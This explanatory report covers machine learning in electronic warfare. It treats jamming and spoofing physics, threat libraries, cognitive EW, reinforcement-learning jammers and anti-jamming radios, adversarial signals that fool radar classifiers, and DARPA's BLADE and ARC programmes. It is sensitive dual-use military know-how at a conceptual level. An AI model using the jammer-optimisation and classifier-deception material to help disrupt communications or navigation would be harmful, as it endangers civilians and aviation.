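# AI in Electronic Warfare: Its Spread and the Military Competition Around It

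## Electronic warfare, machine learning and dual-use technology

Electronic warfare (EW) is the military use of radio and other electromagnetic signals to detect, disrupt or deceive an opponent, and the defence against such use. Its usual targets are radars, radio links, satellite navigation receivers and the control links of drones and missiles. Armies were already jamming radios in the First World War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), nearly every weapon system has since come to depend on the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of frequencies that carries these signals. Militaries use radio to communicate with their own forces, microwaves for radar and satellite links, and infrared to find targets.

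The US Department of Defense published a strategy for the spectrum in October 2020. According to Pomerleau (2020) in *DoD unveils electromagnetic spectrum superiority strategy*, officials wrote that rivals' progress threatened the US military's ability to sense, command and communicate. Their goal is often called spectrum dominance, the ability to use radio frequencies for one's own sensors, links and weapons while denying that use to an opponent. Machine learning is relevant because modern radars and radios can change their signals faster than human analysts can catalogue them.

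### Attack, protection and support

Electronic attack, one of the three parts of EW in US military doctrine, uses electromagnetic energy to degrade or deny an enemy's use of the spectrum. *Objective 3.10*, an engineering course reading on jamming, compares it to the home crowd at an American football game roaring while the visiting quarterback calls his play. He shouts as loudly as before, but his teammates cannot make out his words over the noise.

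Electronic protection keeps one's own equipment working under such an attack. One method is frequency hopping, which Bluetooth headsets also use. A headset hops 1,600 times a second among 79 frequencies, so interference on any one of them has little effect. SINCGARS, a standard US combat radio, hops more than 100 times a second between 30 and 88 MHz.

Electronic support means listening for transmissions to find, identify and locate their sources. A motorist's radar detector is an inexpensive example. It picks up police radar without transmitting anything itself, and the driver decides what to do. Combat aircraft carry a much more capable device of the same kind, the radar warning receiver.

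In practice the parts overlap. What the listeners learn helps plan both attack and protection, and jamming an enemy radar counts as attack but also protects the aircraft flying past it. Terms also vary between authors. In *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Bronk (2025) uses "countermeasures" for the jamming an aircraft does in its own defence, which an American manual would call protection or attack depending on the case.

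### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming drowns out a signal at the receiver with radio energy. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver processes as real. A jammed satellite navigation receiver loses its position, while a spoofed one continues to display a position that is wrong.

Satellite navigation (positioning and timing from satellites such as GPS, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou) is vulnerable to both jamming and spoofing. GPS signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter can overpower them. The FAA's *GPS Interference*, a briefing to an American aviation meeting, notes that the signals also lack authentication and that most devices accept whatever they receive. Spoofing can be harder to notice than jamming. US guidance for pilots in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) warns that its effects may be delayed and may outlast the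 false signal. Airline crews far from any target can get false terrain warnings or drift off their route, and Franklin's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) adds that they may not know at first whether the fault is in their own aircraft.

Radars face the same two threats. A noise jammer hides an aircraft's echo. A deception jammer records the incoming radar pulse and sends back a slightly altered copy, so the radar operator sees an aircraft at the wrong range or in the wrong place.

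### Why distance and power decide

A jammer does not switch a radio off. It competes with the wanted signal at the receiver, and the usual score is the jamming-to-signal ratio, J/S: the power of the jamming divided by the power of the wanted signal, both measured where the receiver is. In open space a signal's power falls with the square of the distance it has travelled, which gives

J/S = (Pj × Gj × Rs²) / (Ps × Gs × Rj²)

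Here P is transmitter power, G is antenna gain, which measures how tightly an antenna concentrates its power in one direction, and R is the distance to the receiver. The letter j marks the jammer and s the sender of the wanted signal.

In an example using numbers from *Objective 3.10*, a missile site receives warnings by radio from a station 80 km away, which transmits 1 kilowatt through an antenna with a gain of 3. An aircraft 75 km from the site jams the link with 2 kilowatts and a gain of 20. The jamming arrives about 15 times as strong as the message, but the receiver can extract the message until the jamming is about 17 times as strong, so the link still works. When the aircraft flies in to 50 km without increasing its power, the ratio rises to about 34 and the link fails.

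Engineers usually give the ratio in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibels is a factor of ten and zero means the two signals are equal. Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, argues that jammer crews pay too little attention to the distance between the two radios whose link they are trying to jam. If the radios move close enough together, their own signal overpowers the jamming, an effect called burn-through. In Warrington's example, a jammer 4 km from a radio blocks its link to a partner 3 km away but not to one within about 2.5 km. A crew that does not know where the second radio is may therefore report success while the enemy is still communicating.

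An aircraft that jams a radar in its own defence is better protected far from the radar than close to it. The radar's pulse has to travel to the aircraft and back, so its echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, while the jamming travels only one way and weakens with the square. *Electromagnetic Attack*, a US Air Force Academy course reading, shows that halving the distance cuts the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) to a quarter, and that at some point on the approach the radar burns through, meaning that the echo is strong enough for it to detect the aircraft despite the jamming.

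Jamming power also has to arrive on the right frequency. When the target's channel is unknown, a jammer can cover the whole band, but if the band is ten times as wide as the channel, only about a tenth of the power falls within it. Knowing more about the signal can therefore reduce the power needed. This is the technical case for putting AI in a jammer. Jack Watling and Noah Sylvia make a version of it in RUSI's *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, arguing that algorithms can produce large numbers of tailored jamming signals, each needing less power for the same effect. But a better signal is of little use if there is a hill between the jammer and the receiver.

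### Threat libraries and software-defined radio

The traditional source of that knowledge is the threat library, a stored catalogue of known enemy signals, each with a prepared response. Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) call the method a "memory game" in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force. Intelligence analysts compile the library from earlier encounters, and ground crews load the relevant part onto the aircraft before the mission. A receiver scans the known bands for bursts of power, reduces each burst to a few measurements, such as average frequency, pulse length and pulse repetition rate, and compares them with the library's entries. If there is a clear match, the crew knows what it is facing.

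Relying on a library of known radar signals worked well while a radar's hardware fixed its signal. Chain Home, the British system of 1938 and the first operational military radar, sent 25 pulses a second because its builders had wired it to do so. Later radars were more sophisticated, but their signals changed slowly, and a good library entry could stay useful for years.

In a software-defined radio, software does the signal processing, so the radio's function can change without new hardware. The same principle applies to radar. Vedula and colleagues compare an older radar to a musical instrument with its own timbre, and a software-defined one to a synthesizer that can imitate the whole orchestra. A software-defined radar can switch signals within seconds, or even from one pulse to the next, and can produce signals that nobody has recorded. Its hardware still leaves faint traces in what it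 transmits, and specialised sensors can sometimes detect them, but turning those traces into something an ordinary aircraft can recognise often takes months or years.

Bronk reports that crews can now reprogram most of the notable Russian and Chinese ground-based and naval radars through a USB connection. This affected American pilots in the weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. F-35s patrolling NATO's eastern border had the best listening equipment of any fighter there, but they did not always recognise Russian air defence radars. In one case, intelligence had already located an S-300 missile battery and the pilots knew what it was, but the aircraft could not identify it, apparently because the Russians were running it in a "war mode" that no NATO sensor had recorded. The episode did no harm, and the aircraft recorded the new signal. A pilot who encountered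 the same mode in combat, from a battery nobody had located, would be in a much worse position.

In research done in 2021, Vedula and colleagues found that routine updates to an aircraft's main flight software took up to two years. Changes to the library were faster, particularly in an emergency, but the whole process still took weeks or months. They estimated that the most agile radars require a response within seconds or minutes. Better staffing and faster paperwork would shorten the process somewhat, but they seem unlikely to close that gap.

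### Cognitive electronic warfare

Cognitive EW is the proposed way to close this gap. It uses machine learning to recognise unfamiliar signals and to choose or adapt the response during the mission. Some designs use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward.

Much automatic equipment falls short of this. A reactive jammer, in Warrington's terms, transmits as soon as it senses a signal it has been instructed to jam. It is fast, but its rule never changes. Adaptive systems can also handle variations that their designers foresaw, such as a known radar whose damaged antenna distorts its signal. Vedula and colleagues reserve the word "cognitive" for systems that can learn or retrain while in use. Such a system might watch an enemy radio hop between frequencies and predict the next hop. It can also judge a radar by its behaviour.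 A radar that suddenly switches on, changes its signal and holds its beam on a moving aircraft is probably a threat, whether or not the library has an entry for it.

Sellers and officials use terms more loosely, and "AI-enabled EW" may refer to ground-based software that helps analysts sort recordings. Such software can be very useful without being cognitive EW. A practical test for cognitive EW is whether the system changes its own behaviour during the mission in response to what it has just observed.

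Designers of machine-learning systems still need a library of recorded signals to train them, and the systems perform better with good intelligence about the area. In a crowded spectrum, an unfamiliar signal may come from equipment unrelated to the fighting. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Why counter-drone systems need to detect what they don't recognize* makes this point about the signals that drone detectors pick up. Bronk raises a related problem that seems more serious. If an aircraft invents a new jamming signal in flight, allied aircraft will receive it too, and their sensors will class it as unknown and possibly hostile. He regards this kind of friendly fire in the spectrum as a major risk that developers must overcome before anyone fields such systems at scale.

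EW is closely related to cyber warfare, but in Bronk's simple version of the distinction, EW uses pulses of electromagnetic energy and cyber warfare uses digital code. An attacker might combine the two by first breaking into an air defence network to learn how its software interprets radar returns, and later transmitting a signal designed to fill the operators' screens with false aircraft. The break-in is a cyber operation and the transmission is EW, though the result may look like a hack to the operators.

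The word "cognitive" also causes confusion. Chinese military writers use "cognitive domain operations" to mean psychological warfare that uses information to influence how people think, from peacetime public opinion to wartime decisions, as China Brief's *Cognitive Domain Operations* (2019) explains. The English term "cognitive warfare" is related, and Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026) complain in *Cognitive Warfare* that even specialists define it inconsistently. Both terms concern human minds, whereas cognitive EW concerns radios and radars, so a Chinese text or budget line about the cognitive domain is not evidence of work on smarter jammers.

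### What makes the technology dual-use

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, and in EW it includes basic components. *Realizing cognitive EW in a single VPX slot* (Couture, 2026), written for a company that sells EW equipment, describes the ideal hardware as a combination of an ordinary processor, a graphics processor for machine learning, and a field-programmable gate array (a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after it leaves the factory) for the fastest signal processing. Makers of mobile network equipment use all three kinds of chip. The Georgia Tech Research Institute used commercial off-the-shelf hardware for Angry Kitten, a jammer that it began developing in 2012 to imitate enemy systems.

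The methods also overlap. A cognitive radio automatically finds free frequencies and moves to them, which relieves congestion for civilian users and makes military radios hard to jam. India's defence research organisation is developing a vehicle-mounted jammer to use against such radios, according to The Tribune's *DRDO develops jammer to counter AI-enabled ‘smart’ radios*. Some companies sell to both markets. NxGenComm (2026), an American firm, advertises a single platform for private 5G networks and electronic warfare, and its new receiver uses the same software to sort 5G and Wi-Fi signals and to pick out drone links and jammers. A customs officer inspecting such equipment would have trouble telling whether the buyer intended it for civilian or military use.

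Machine learning needs many correctly labelled examples, but recordings of enemy radars are scarce, often poor in quality and usually secret. Vedula and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that collecting and preparing data makes up 80% of the work on a system of this kind, and they conclude that commercial methods do not transfer to EW without considerable development. A state that buys or smuggles the chips therefore gets a capable radio but still has to learn which signals to jam. War is one way to learn this, and countries that work closely with Ukraine's forces have already learned a good deal from the constant changes of frequency there.

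### Three questions and the evidence on them

It is hard to establish whether AI makes control of the spectrum more valuable, because each kind of evidence has limits. Simulations can show that a jammer that learns beats one that does not, but only under conditions the researchers chose. Military trials test real equipment, though usually against a cooperative opponent, and the armed forces publish only part of the results. Observers in Ukraine see which equipment survives against an enemy who adapts, but they can rarely inspect a jammer to check whether it learns.

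Investigators trace how AI-enabled jammers, and their parts and software, spread between states by taking apart captured equipment and following trade records. These methods work better for chips than for code. Export control lists and international agreements show what governments have restricted, but not how much gets through.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether competition among major powers leads to faster and less safe deployment. Procurement and spending data can help show whether there is an arms race, in which rival states respond to each other by building up arms faster than they otherwise would. Researchers use formal models to work out when a race would give states an incentive to skimp on safety, but the results depend heavily on the assumptions. The closest to direct evidence of skimping is in records of test and evaluation, the checks of whether a system works and is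 safe before it is widely fielded, but much of that material is secret. Researchers studying the danger of escalation have to rely largely on crisis games with human players or AI models. Harm to civilians is already documented in aviation and shipping reports of lost or false satellite positions.

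## Simulation studies of machine learning in jammers and radars

Researchers usually test cognitive EW in simulation before anyone builds a device. They write one program for the radio or radar, another for the jammer, and a model of how signals weaken between them, then run the simulation thousands of times. This is cheap, and they can repeat a run with only one thing changed to measure how much a learning algorithm gains over a fixed rule. The method's weakness is that the same researchers write the programs for both sides.

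### Sensing, classifying, acting and judging

A learning jammer or radar repeats four steps: its receiver records a short stretch of the spectrum, software classifies what is there, the transmitter acts, and the software measures the effect and adjusts its next choice. An aircraft with a threat library already does the first three, but without the fourth it will keep repeating a response that fails.

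*Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026) describes a learning loop for a radar that shares a crowded band with other radars and ordinary users. The radar trains its policy, the rule that turns an observation into an action, on the signals it receives. The policy then picks the next transmission based on a prediction of what the band will look like. The setting is peaceful, but the same loop works if one of the other users is a jammer.

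*A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) simulates a radar that identifies jamming and adapts to it. The jammer switches between three methods: noise on the radar's own frequency, a single false target, and a dense cluster of false targets. A neural network identifies the method, a separate listen-only receiver measures the details of the jamming, and a second program chooses the radar's next waveform. The classifier was 14.51% more accurate than a simpler neural network but only 1.41% more accurate than a support vector machine, a method from the 1990s. The newer technique seems to add little to recognition when there are only three fairly distinct kinds of jamming to tell apart.

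### How a neural network classifies a signal

A digital receiver records a radio wave as a series of number pairs, called I and Q. Each pair gives the wave's strength and its phase, or how far it is through its cycle, at one instant. In *CorteXforge*, Joly, Cardoso and Gorce (2026) fed their network 1,024 of these pairs per example. Other researchers first convert the pairs into a spectrogram, a picture of frequency against time, and use a network designed for images.

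The classes are usually types of modulation, the way a transmitter varies its wave. In a linear chirp, common in radar, the frequency rises or falls at a steady rate during the pulse. In a Barker code, the phase flips by 180 degrees in a set pattern. Knowing the modulation narrows down which radar is transmitting, but is not enough to identify it.

A network of this kind is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, and the network of Joly and colleagues has 4.9 million of them. The first layers pick out short patterns, such as a sudden jump in phase, and later layers combine them. The last layer gives one probability per class. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the correct label and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes through the data, the researchers test the network on examples they kept out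 of the training data.

Noise greatly affects accuracy, so an accuracy figure means little without the noise level. Joly and colleagues reached 61.4% accuracy on a widely used set of synthetic signals with 24 modulation types, where guessing would give about 4%. That average covers signals from a hundred times weaker than the noise to a thousand times stronger. Accuracy on strong signals alone exceeded 90%.

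The design is also flawed for military use because its probabilities always add up to 100% across the known classes. A signal of a new type therefore still receives a familiar label, sometimes with high confidence. *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence* (2026) criticises the usual assumption that every type is known beforehand, because the number of possible modulations is enormous and intruders may be present. Its proposed method maps where the known types fall in the network's internal measurements and flags any signal that falls elsewhere as unknown.

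*Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) similarly distinguishes recognising a known transmitter from noticing one that is absent from the training data. Noticing an unknown transmitter is useful because the crew learns that the library doesn't cover it, but it doesn't identify a response that would work, which a machine has to find by trial and error.

### Reinforcement learning for jammers and radios

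To set up reinforcement learning, researchers define the state (the information the program has when it chooses), the actions it can choose from, and the reward (a number it receives afterwards).

Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, give a clear example from the defender's side, in work that the US Army funded. Their radio's state is whether the jammer hit its last transmission. Its action is a choice of power level, modulation and, in the fullest version, channel. Its reward is the amount of data that gets through. The program keeps a table with one estimate, Q, for each pair of state and action, and after every transmission it corrects the entry it has just used:

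new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the old state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the new state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for the new state, so the program values an action partly for the state it leads to. The learning rate α, set to 0.1 in the study, determines the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ, set to 0.95, determines how much future rewards count. If an entry is 2, the reward is 3 and the highest entry for the new state is 2, the correction is 0.1 × (3 + 1.9 − 2) and the entry rises to 2.29.

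At first the radio picks its actions at random. As the table fills, it increasingly picks the action with the highest entry, but it still experiments about 1% of the time in case something has changed. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates Q instead.

The choice of reward shapes a system's behaviour. Against noise jamming, Wang and colleagues give their radar 30 points for a clear pulse and deduct 100 for a completely jammed one, so one completely jammed pulse outweighs three clear ones. Other pulses score somewhere in between, depending on how much stronger the echo is than the interference.

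A jammer can use the same method. In *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026), the jammer chooses a combination of waveform, channel and power, and its reward balances disruption against the risk of detection. When the defenders notice the jamming, they move to another channel, and the jammer loses time searching for them again. It also receives the outcome it learns from one time frame after each action.

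Outside a simulation, a jammer may get no feedback on whether its jamming worked. Jamming acts on the enemy's receiver, but the jammer mostly picks up the transmitter, which may keep sending whether or not anyone can make out the message. Silence, repeated messages, a rise in power or a change of channel can be indirect signs of success, but all are ambiguous. A radio that hops on a schedule changes channel anyway, and an operator may fall silent because he has finished speaking. Human jammer crews already misjudge their success, as Warrington's example of the two nearby radios showed, and an algorithm that rewards itself for a false success will learn the wrong tactics faster than a crew would.

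The defender is better placed because the receiver is on its side and can report what got through. Sagduyu and colleagues give their radio this kind of feedback. They also consider a receiver that cannot reliably tell when it is under attack, in which case the state is the total power it receives. The receiver's reports must also travel over the air, where a jammer may block them.

### A radio hopping over ten channels

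A small example shows what learning can and cannot do for a jammer. A radio hops over 10 channels, and a jammer can block one channel at a time. Each side chooses before it can see the other's choice. If p₁ to p₁₀ are the shares of time that the radio spends on each channel, and q₁ to q₁₀ are the jammer's shares, then

hit rate = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p₁₀q₁₀

If the radio hops completely at random, every p is 0.1 and the hit rate is 0.1 × (q₁ + … + q₁₀). The jammer's shares always add up to 1, so it hits 10% of transmissions under any strategy, whether it stays on one channel, sweeps through all ten or runs the best possible learning algorithm.

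Now suppose that the radio spends 40% of its time on channel 3 and about 6.7% on each of the other nine channels. A jammer that picks channels at random still hits 10% of the hops. A jammer that keeps a tally will find channel 3 in use for about 40 of the first 100 hops and each other channel for about 7. If it then stays on channel 3, it hits 40%. This takes a counter but no neural network. If the jammer instead divided its time in the same proportions as the radio, it would hit only 0.4² + 9 × 0.067², or about 20%.

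A radio that uses its channels equally is still vulnerable if their order is predictable. If it steps through ten channels in order, it uses each exactly 10% of the time, but a jammer that records which channel follows which will soon hit nearly every transmission. *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (2026) models a similar jammer, which counts the drone radio's past channel changes. The more often the radio has switched from one particular channel to another, the more likely the jammer is to target that second channel next. The radio also learns, and its reward includes a small bonus for keeping its choices random.

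A learning jammer exploits patterns in how a radio chooses channels. If the radio has no pattern, the jammer can raise its score only by covering more channels, which requires more equipment or spreading its power more thinly.

Real radios transmit in patterns, often for good reasons. Some channels are noisy and others are busy, so a radio that tries to send as much data as possible keeps returning to the few good ones. A radio that learns to find those channels may therefore create the kind of pattern that a learning jammer tries to detect.

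### Radios that learn to avoid jamming

The closest published match to the ten-channel example uses twelve channels. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers*, simulated 10,000 time slots with one channel jammed in each, and averaged the results over 20 runs. A jammer that chose channels at random hit 8.3% of the transmissions, or one in twelve, which matches the formula. The most effective jammer they tested used the radio's past behaviour and the state of the channels to predict which channels the radio would favour. It hit 17.2% of the transmissions from a radio using an existing learning method, which selects channels for the best data rate without accounting for the jammer's predictions.

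Chen and Zhou's own radio also applies a penalty for exposure to the jammer, which brought the hit rate down to 13.4% while delivering almost the same amount of data. A stricter version, which caps the risk the radio may take in any slot, lowered the rate to 10.8% and kept 95.9% of the data. At a hit rate of 8.5%, close to chance, the radio lost about 18% of its data because it had to use poor channels as often as good ones.

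Compared with random jamming, predictive jamming raised the hits on the exposure-conscious radio from 8.3% to 13.4%, an increase of more than half, but reduced the data delivered by only about a tenth. The added jamming might be a nuisance for a video link, but it could matter more for a link that must deliver one short command at the right moment.

Chen and Zhou generously assume that their radio receives the jammer's exact odds of attacking each channel before each hop. A real radio would have to estimate these odds, and Chen and Zhou show that an error of, for example, 5 percentage points can push the risk up to 5 points over the limit. They also assume that the jammer commits to its attack before the radio transmits, which rules out a jammer quick enough to detect a transmission and block the rest of it.

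Sagduyu and colleagues study a reactive jammer that listens on a channel and attacks when it detects enough energy there. After an attack it often raises its detection threshold to save power, and after a quiet slot it lowers the threshold to detect weaker signals. With two channels available, a learning radio collected a total reward of about 43,700, compared with 22,200 for a radio that transmitted at a fixed power and changed channels periodically. On a single channel, where the learning radio could adjust only its power, it collected about 36,600, while the fixed-power radio collected 429.

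The enormous gap on one channel is mostly due to the baseline. The fixed radio always transmits at full power, so the jammer detects it easily and then jams it with a signal a hundred times as strong. The learning radio learns to transmit just quietly enough to escape detection. An experienced operator would probably try that too, so a comparison with a sensible fixed power level would have been more informative. The experiment shows that the radio can learn the right level without the threshold being given in advance, and can relearn it when conditions change. Each time the jammer moved closer to the transmitter, the share of jammed transmissions rose sharply and then fell within a few training episodes. But each episode is 200 transmissions, so even a quick recovery may mean a long interruption for a soldier on the radio.

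*Anti-Jamming Games in Multi-Band Wireless Ad Hoc Networks* (2021) considers a jammer that sweeps through the channels one group at a time. If it checks one of ten channels in each slot and a radio has stayed undisturbed on the same channel for five slots, the jammer has already searched five others, and the chance that it reaches the radio's channel next is one in five. After eight slots, the chance is one in two. The radio's best policy is to stay for a fixed number of slots and then hop. Against a single radio, a jammer that reacts to what it finds does no better than one that sweeps blindly, so the arms race, as the paper calls it, reaches an equilibrium for these two jammers. It could start again if one side introduced a method outside the model.

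### Placing radars among jammers

Machine learning can also help position radars before they start transmitting. In *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose positions for four radars with three enemy jammers nearby. Two of the researchers work for China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defence company, and the others are at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences.

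The simulated area measures 20 by 120 km. At points 100 metres apart, the model calculates the radars' combined chance of detecting a target, and it counts a point as covered if that chance is at least 50%. The program places one radar at a time, using inputs that include a map of the detection chances so far and the positions of the jammers. Its basic reward depends on the share of the area covered. It was trained on 200,000 random layouts of jammers.

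The researchers then compared the learned program on 500 new layouts with two conventional search methods, which start from many candidate solutions and gradually improve them. The learned program covered 93.94% of the area on average, and the other methods covered 93.75% and 93.79%, a difference of about 4 square kilometres out of 2,400. The learned program was much faster, taking a quarter of a second per layout, while the conventional methods took 25 and 31 minutes.

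Cai and colleagues describe this as roughly 7,000 times faster, but the comparison favours their program because it ran on a graphics processor, the conventional methods ran on an ordinary one, and the time excludes training. The researchers also guided the program. They had noticed that radars on the edge of the permitted zone provide most of the coverage, so they allowed positions only there, and they penalised the program for departing too far from even spacing. Without the penalty, all the radars drifted in the same direction and coverage dropped to 88.80%, below both conventional methods.

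An answer in a quarter of a second is most valuable when the jammers are moving, but in this study they stand still in positions that the program knows exactly. The test layouts also come from the same random process as the training layouts. The researchers plan to add moving jammers. For now, the result is a faster way to solve a planning problem, useful to a headquarters comparing hundreds of possible deployments but still some way from a radar network that can outmanoeuvre an enemy.

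### Deceptive signals against learned classifiers

Using a neural network in a radar makes it vulnerable to adversarial examples. These are inputs with small, carefully chosen changes that can make the network give the wrong answer, even though they look almost the same to a person or to conventional software. Computer scientists first studied them mainly with photographs. In electronic warfare, the opponent routinely supplies part of the input.

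*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether slight changes to jamming signals could fool neural networks that identify the type of jamming a radar faces. A radar that mistakes one type for another may pick the wrong countermeasure or lose its target. The researchers, from China's National University of Defense Technology, trained nine networks of different designs on ten types of simulated jamming. All nine were more than 98% accurate on unaltered signals. The researchers then used one network to design the changes and checked whether they also fooled the other eight. This makes the test more realistic, because an attacker would rarely have a copy of the enemy's software.

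On average, 67.0% of the altered signals fooled a network that the attacker had not practised on, compared with 56.7% for the best earlier method. The networks' high accuracy on unaltered signals evidently did not protect them. Success depended a good deal on how similar the target network was to the one the attacker had practised on, and it averaged about 43% between the least compatible design families.

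The attack is much less certain to work on a real radar. Xing and colleagues simulated their signals because recordings of real engagements are classified, and they have not yet transmitted an altered signal through real hardware. Their model leaves out echoes from terrain and some effects of fast movement. Preparing one signal took about 0.8 seconds, but engagements between radars and jammers can require a response within microseconds. The alterations also raised the background noise in the radar's processed signal by 5.8 decibels, nearly a factor of four. The researchers consider this tolerable for the radar's automatic detector, but a radar that monitors its own noise level might detect the increase.

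The result still weakens the case for learned classifiers as a simple replacement for the threat library. While a library fails on signals that nobody has recorded, a network can fail even on a signal that appeared many times in its training data, if the sender has altered it to deceive such a network.

### From simulated to real signals

Joly and colleagues, whose work the French defence ministry's innovation agency supported, provide the best measurement of what simulation misses. They took the network that had scored 61.4% on synthetic signals and tested it, without further training, on signals that real radios had sent across a room. The 24 modulation types and the data format were the same, but accuracy fell to 23.2%. It did not clearly improve with stronger signals, so ordinary noise cannot explain the drop. Real transmitters drift slightly off frequency, their amplifiers distort the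 signal, and the waves bounce off surfaces on their way to the receiver. The synthetic training signals reproduced too little of this.

Conditions in that room were also much easier than on a battlefield, because it is shielded against outside signals and partly lined with absorbing material, and the radios in it do not move. The researchers warn that their recordings lack the interference and movement of an open environment.

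In *Approaching Domain Generalization with Embeddings for Robust Discrimination and Recognition* (2025), however, a network trained only on synthetic signals performed well on real signals from practical wireless protocols. But engineers can simulate a known protocol from its specification, which they don't have for an enemy radar's war mode. Joly and colleagues found that training on synthetic data and then on a small number of real recordings worked better than training on the same recordings alone, so simulation can reduce the amount of real data a military needs but not replace it.

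Movement also complicates signal classification because it shifts a signal's frequency. *Doppler Invariant CNN for Signal Classification* (2025), a study with US Air Force funding, presents a network designed to be unaffected by these shifts, so the training data need not include examples of them. The paper's introduction states that the gap between test results and real-world performance "remains unclear" for this kind of deep learning.

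Unfamiliar emitters are even harder to simulate. In an experiment, an "unknown" signal is usually a type that the researchers thought of and left out of the training data. A reserve mode that an enemy keeps secret until the first week of a war may not resemble any type they considered.

The simulated opponent is often the weakest part of these studies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for EH-Enabled Cognitive-IoT Under Jamming Attacks*, Abdolkhani, Abdel Khalek and Hamouda (2025) train a battery-powered sensor against a jammer that switches on and off at random. They chose this design because a jammer that rests saves energy and is harder to find, but the jammer never changes its behaviour in response to the sensor. Sagduyu and colleagues object to the widespread use of jammers that ignore the other side, and argue that a policy trained against one fails when a sophisticated jammer adapts.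 Their own jammer reacts, but always by the same rule: it has an 80% probability of staying on the channel after a hit and an 80% probability of moving away after a miss. A human opponent who noticed that the radio had learned this rule would change it or switch to a tactic the radio had never encountered.

These studies only partly answer whether AI makes control of the spectrum more valuable. In them, a learning jammer or radio has an advantage over an opponent that behaves predictably, but the advantage shrinks when the opponent randomises or learns. None of the experiments measures the effect on the wider battle.

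### Open methods and secret recordings

Much of this research is free to download, including work by military institutions and arms companies. White, Hosford and Ritchie (2026), in *RadarML*, released about two million recordings of radar pulses and software for training a classifier on them. Hosford works at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the British defence ministry, which helped pay for the project. Joly and colleagues have published their software and nearly three million recordings. The US Air Force study of moving transmitters is marked as approved for public release.

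The computing requirements are also low. Chen and Zhou ran their experiments on a laptop-class processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. A competent graduate student in almost any country could repeat them.

This openness does not extend to military radar signals. White and colleagues took many of their waveforms from published literature and transmitted them in a Wi-Fi band, inside a chamber that absorbs echoes. Their collection contains the general types of pulse that radars use, but no recordings of actual military radars.

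## Military trials and fielded systems

A military trial uses real transmitters in the open air, so it can expose problems that a simulation leaves out. The systems that armed forces and companies describe as AI-enabled fall into four groups: research (software in a laboratory), trial (a prototype on a test range or in flight), fielded (equipment that operational units use) and announced (planned but not yet built). A jammer can belong to two groups because a force may field its hardware years before its learning software is ready.

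### BLADE and ARC

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began its Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) programme in 2010. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025), it targeted adaptive radios, including battlefield radios, command networks and mobile phones used to trigger roadside bombs. DARPA's programme page, *BLADE*, describes the existing way of developing countermeasures as manual laboratory work. BLADE's networked jammers were supposed to do that work in the field. They would characterise an unfamiliar radio, build and test a jamming signal, and adjust it based on the radio's reaction to cause the most disruption with the least power.

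The hardest part is judging whether the jamming worked, since a jammer can't observe the enemy's receiver. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015), a budget document, reported that BLADE had assessed its own effects accurately and in real time during 2014. It gave no accuracy figure, and the programme's future military users had defined the test networks. The team also ran open-air ground tests at Fort Huachuca, an Army base in Arizona.

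Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, announced flight tests in June 2016. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA, Lockheed Demo Cognitive Electronic Warfare System* (2016) reported that the aircraft, a modified Piper Navajo small propeller plane, picked up signals from military radios, mobile phones and specialised data links. The company's announcement, carried in RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016), credited BLADE with countering advanced threats "in minutes, not months". That would be much faster than laboratory work, but many radio messages last less than a minute.

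By then DARPA had stopped funding BLADE because the programme was complete. Its funding had fallen from $18.1 million in 2014 to $5 million in 2015. A Navy warfare centre at Crane, Indiana, received some of the software for its own project, and DARPA planned to pass other components to an Army research centre for "further maturation and hardening". Such a handover is a normal outcome for DARPA, but it does not mean that the military fielded BLADE.

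The companion programme, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), began in 2012 and dealt with radars. DARPA described the same loop that researchers simulate: the software had to pick an unknown radar out of the surrounding signals, work out how dangerous it was, transmit a countermeasure, and judge from the radar's behaviour whether the countermeasure had worked.

BAE Systems was one contractor on DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project, and another was a team of Leidos and Exelis. ASDNews' *Exelis, Leidos Continue Work to Counter Future Radar Threats* (2015) reported that the team's work was expected to produce an adaptive protection system for aircraft "within the next five years". BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016) announced a further $13.3 million for the company. This brought its total to $35.5 million, according to Mönch's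 *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project*. BAE said that it had already countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test environment, where the simulated radar reacts to the jamming, and that it would now prepare the technology for aircraft such as fifth-generation fighters, the generation that includes the F-35.

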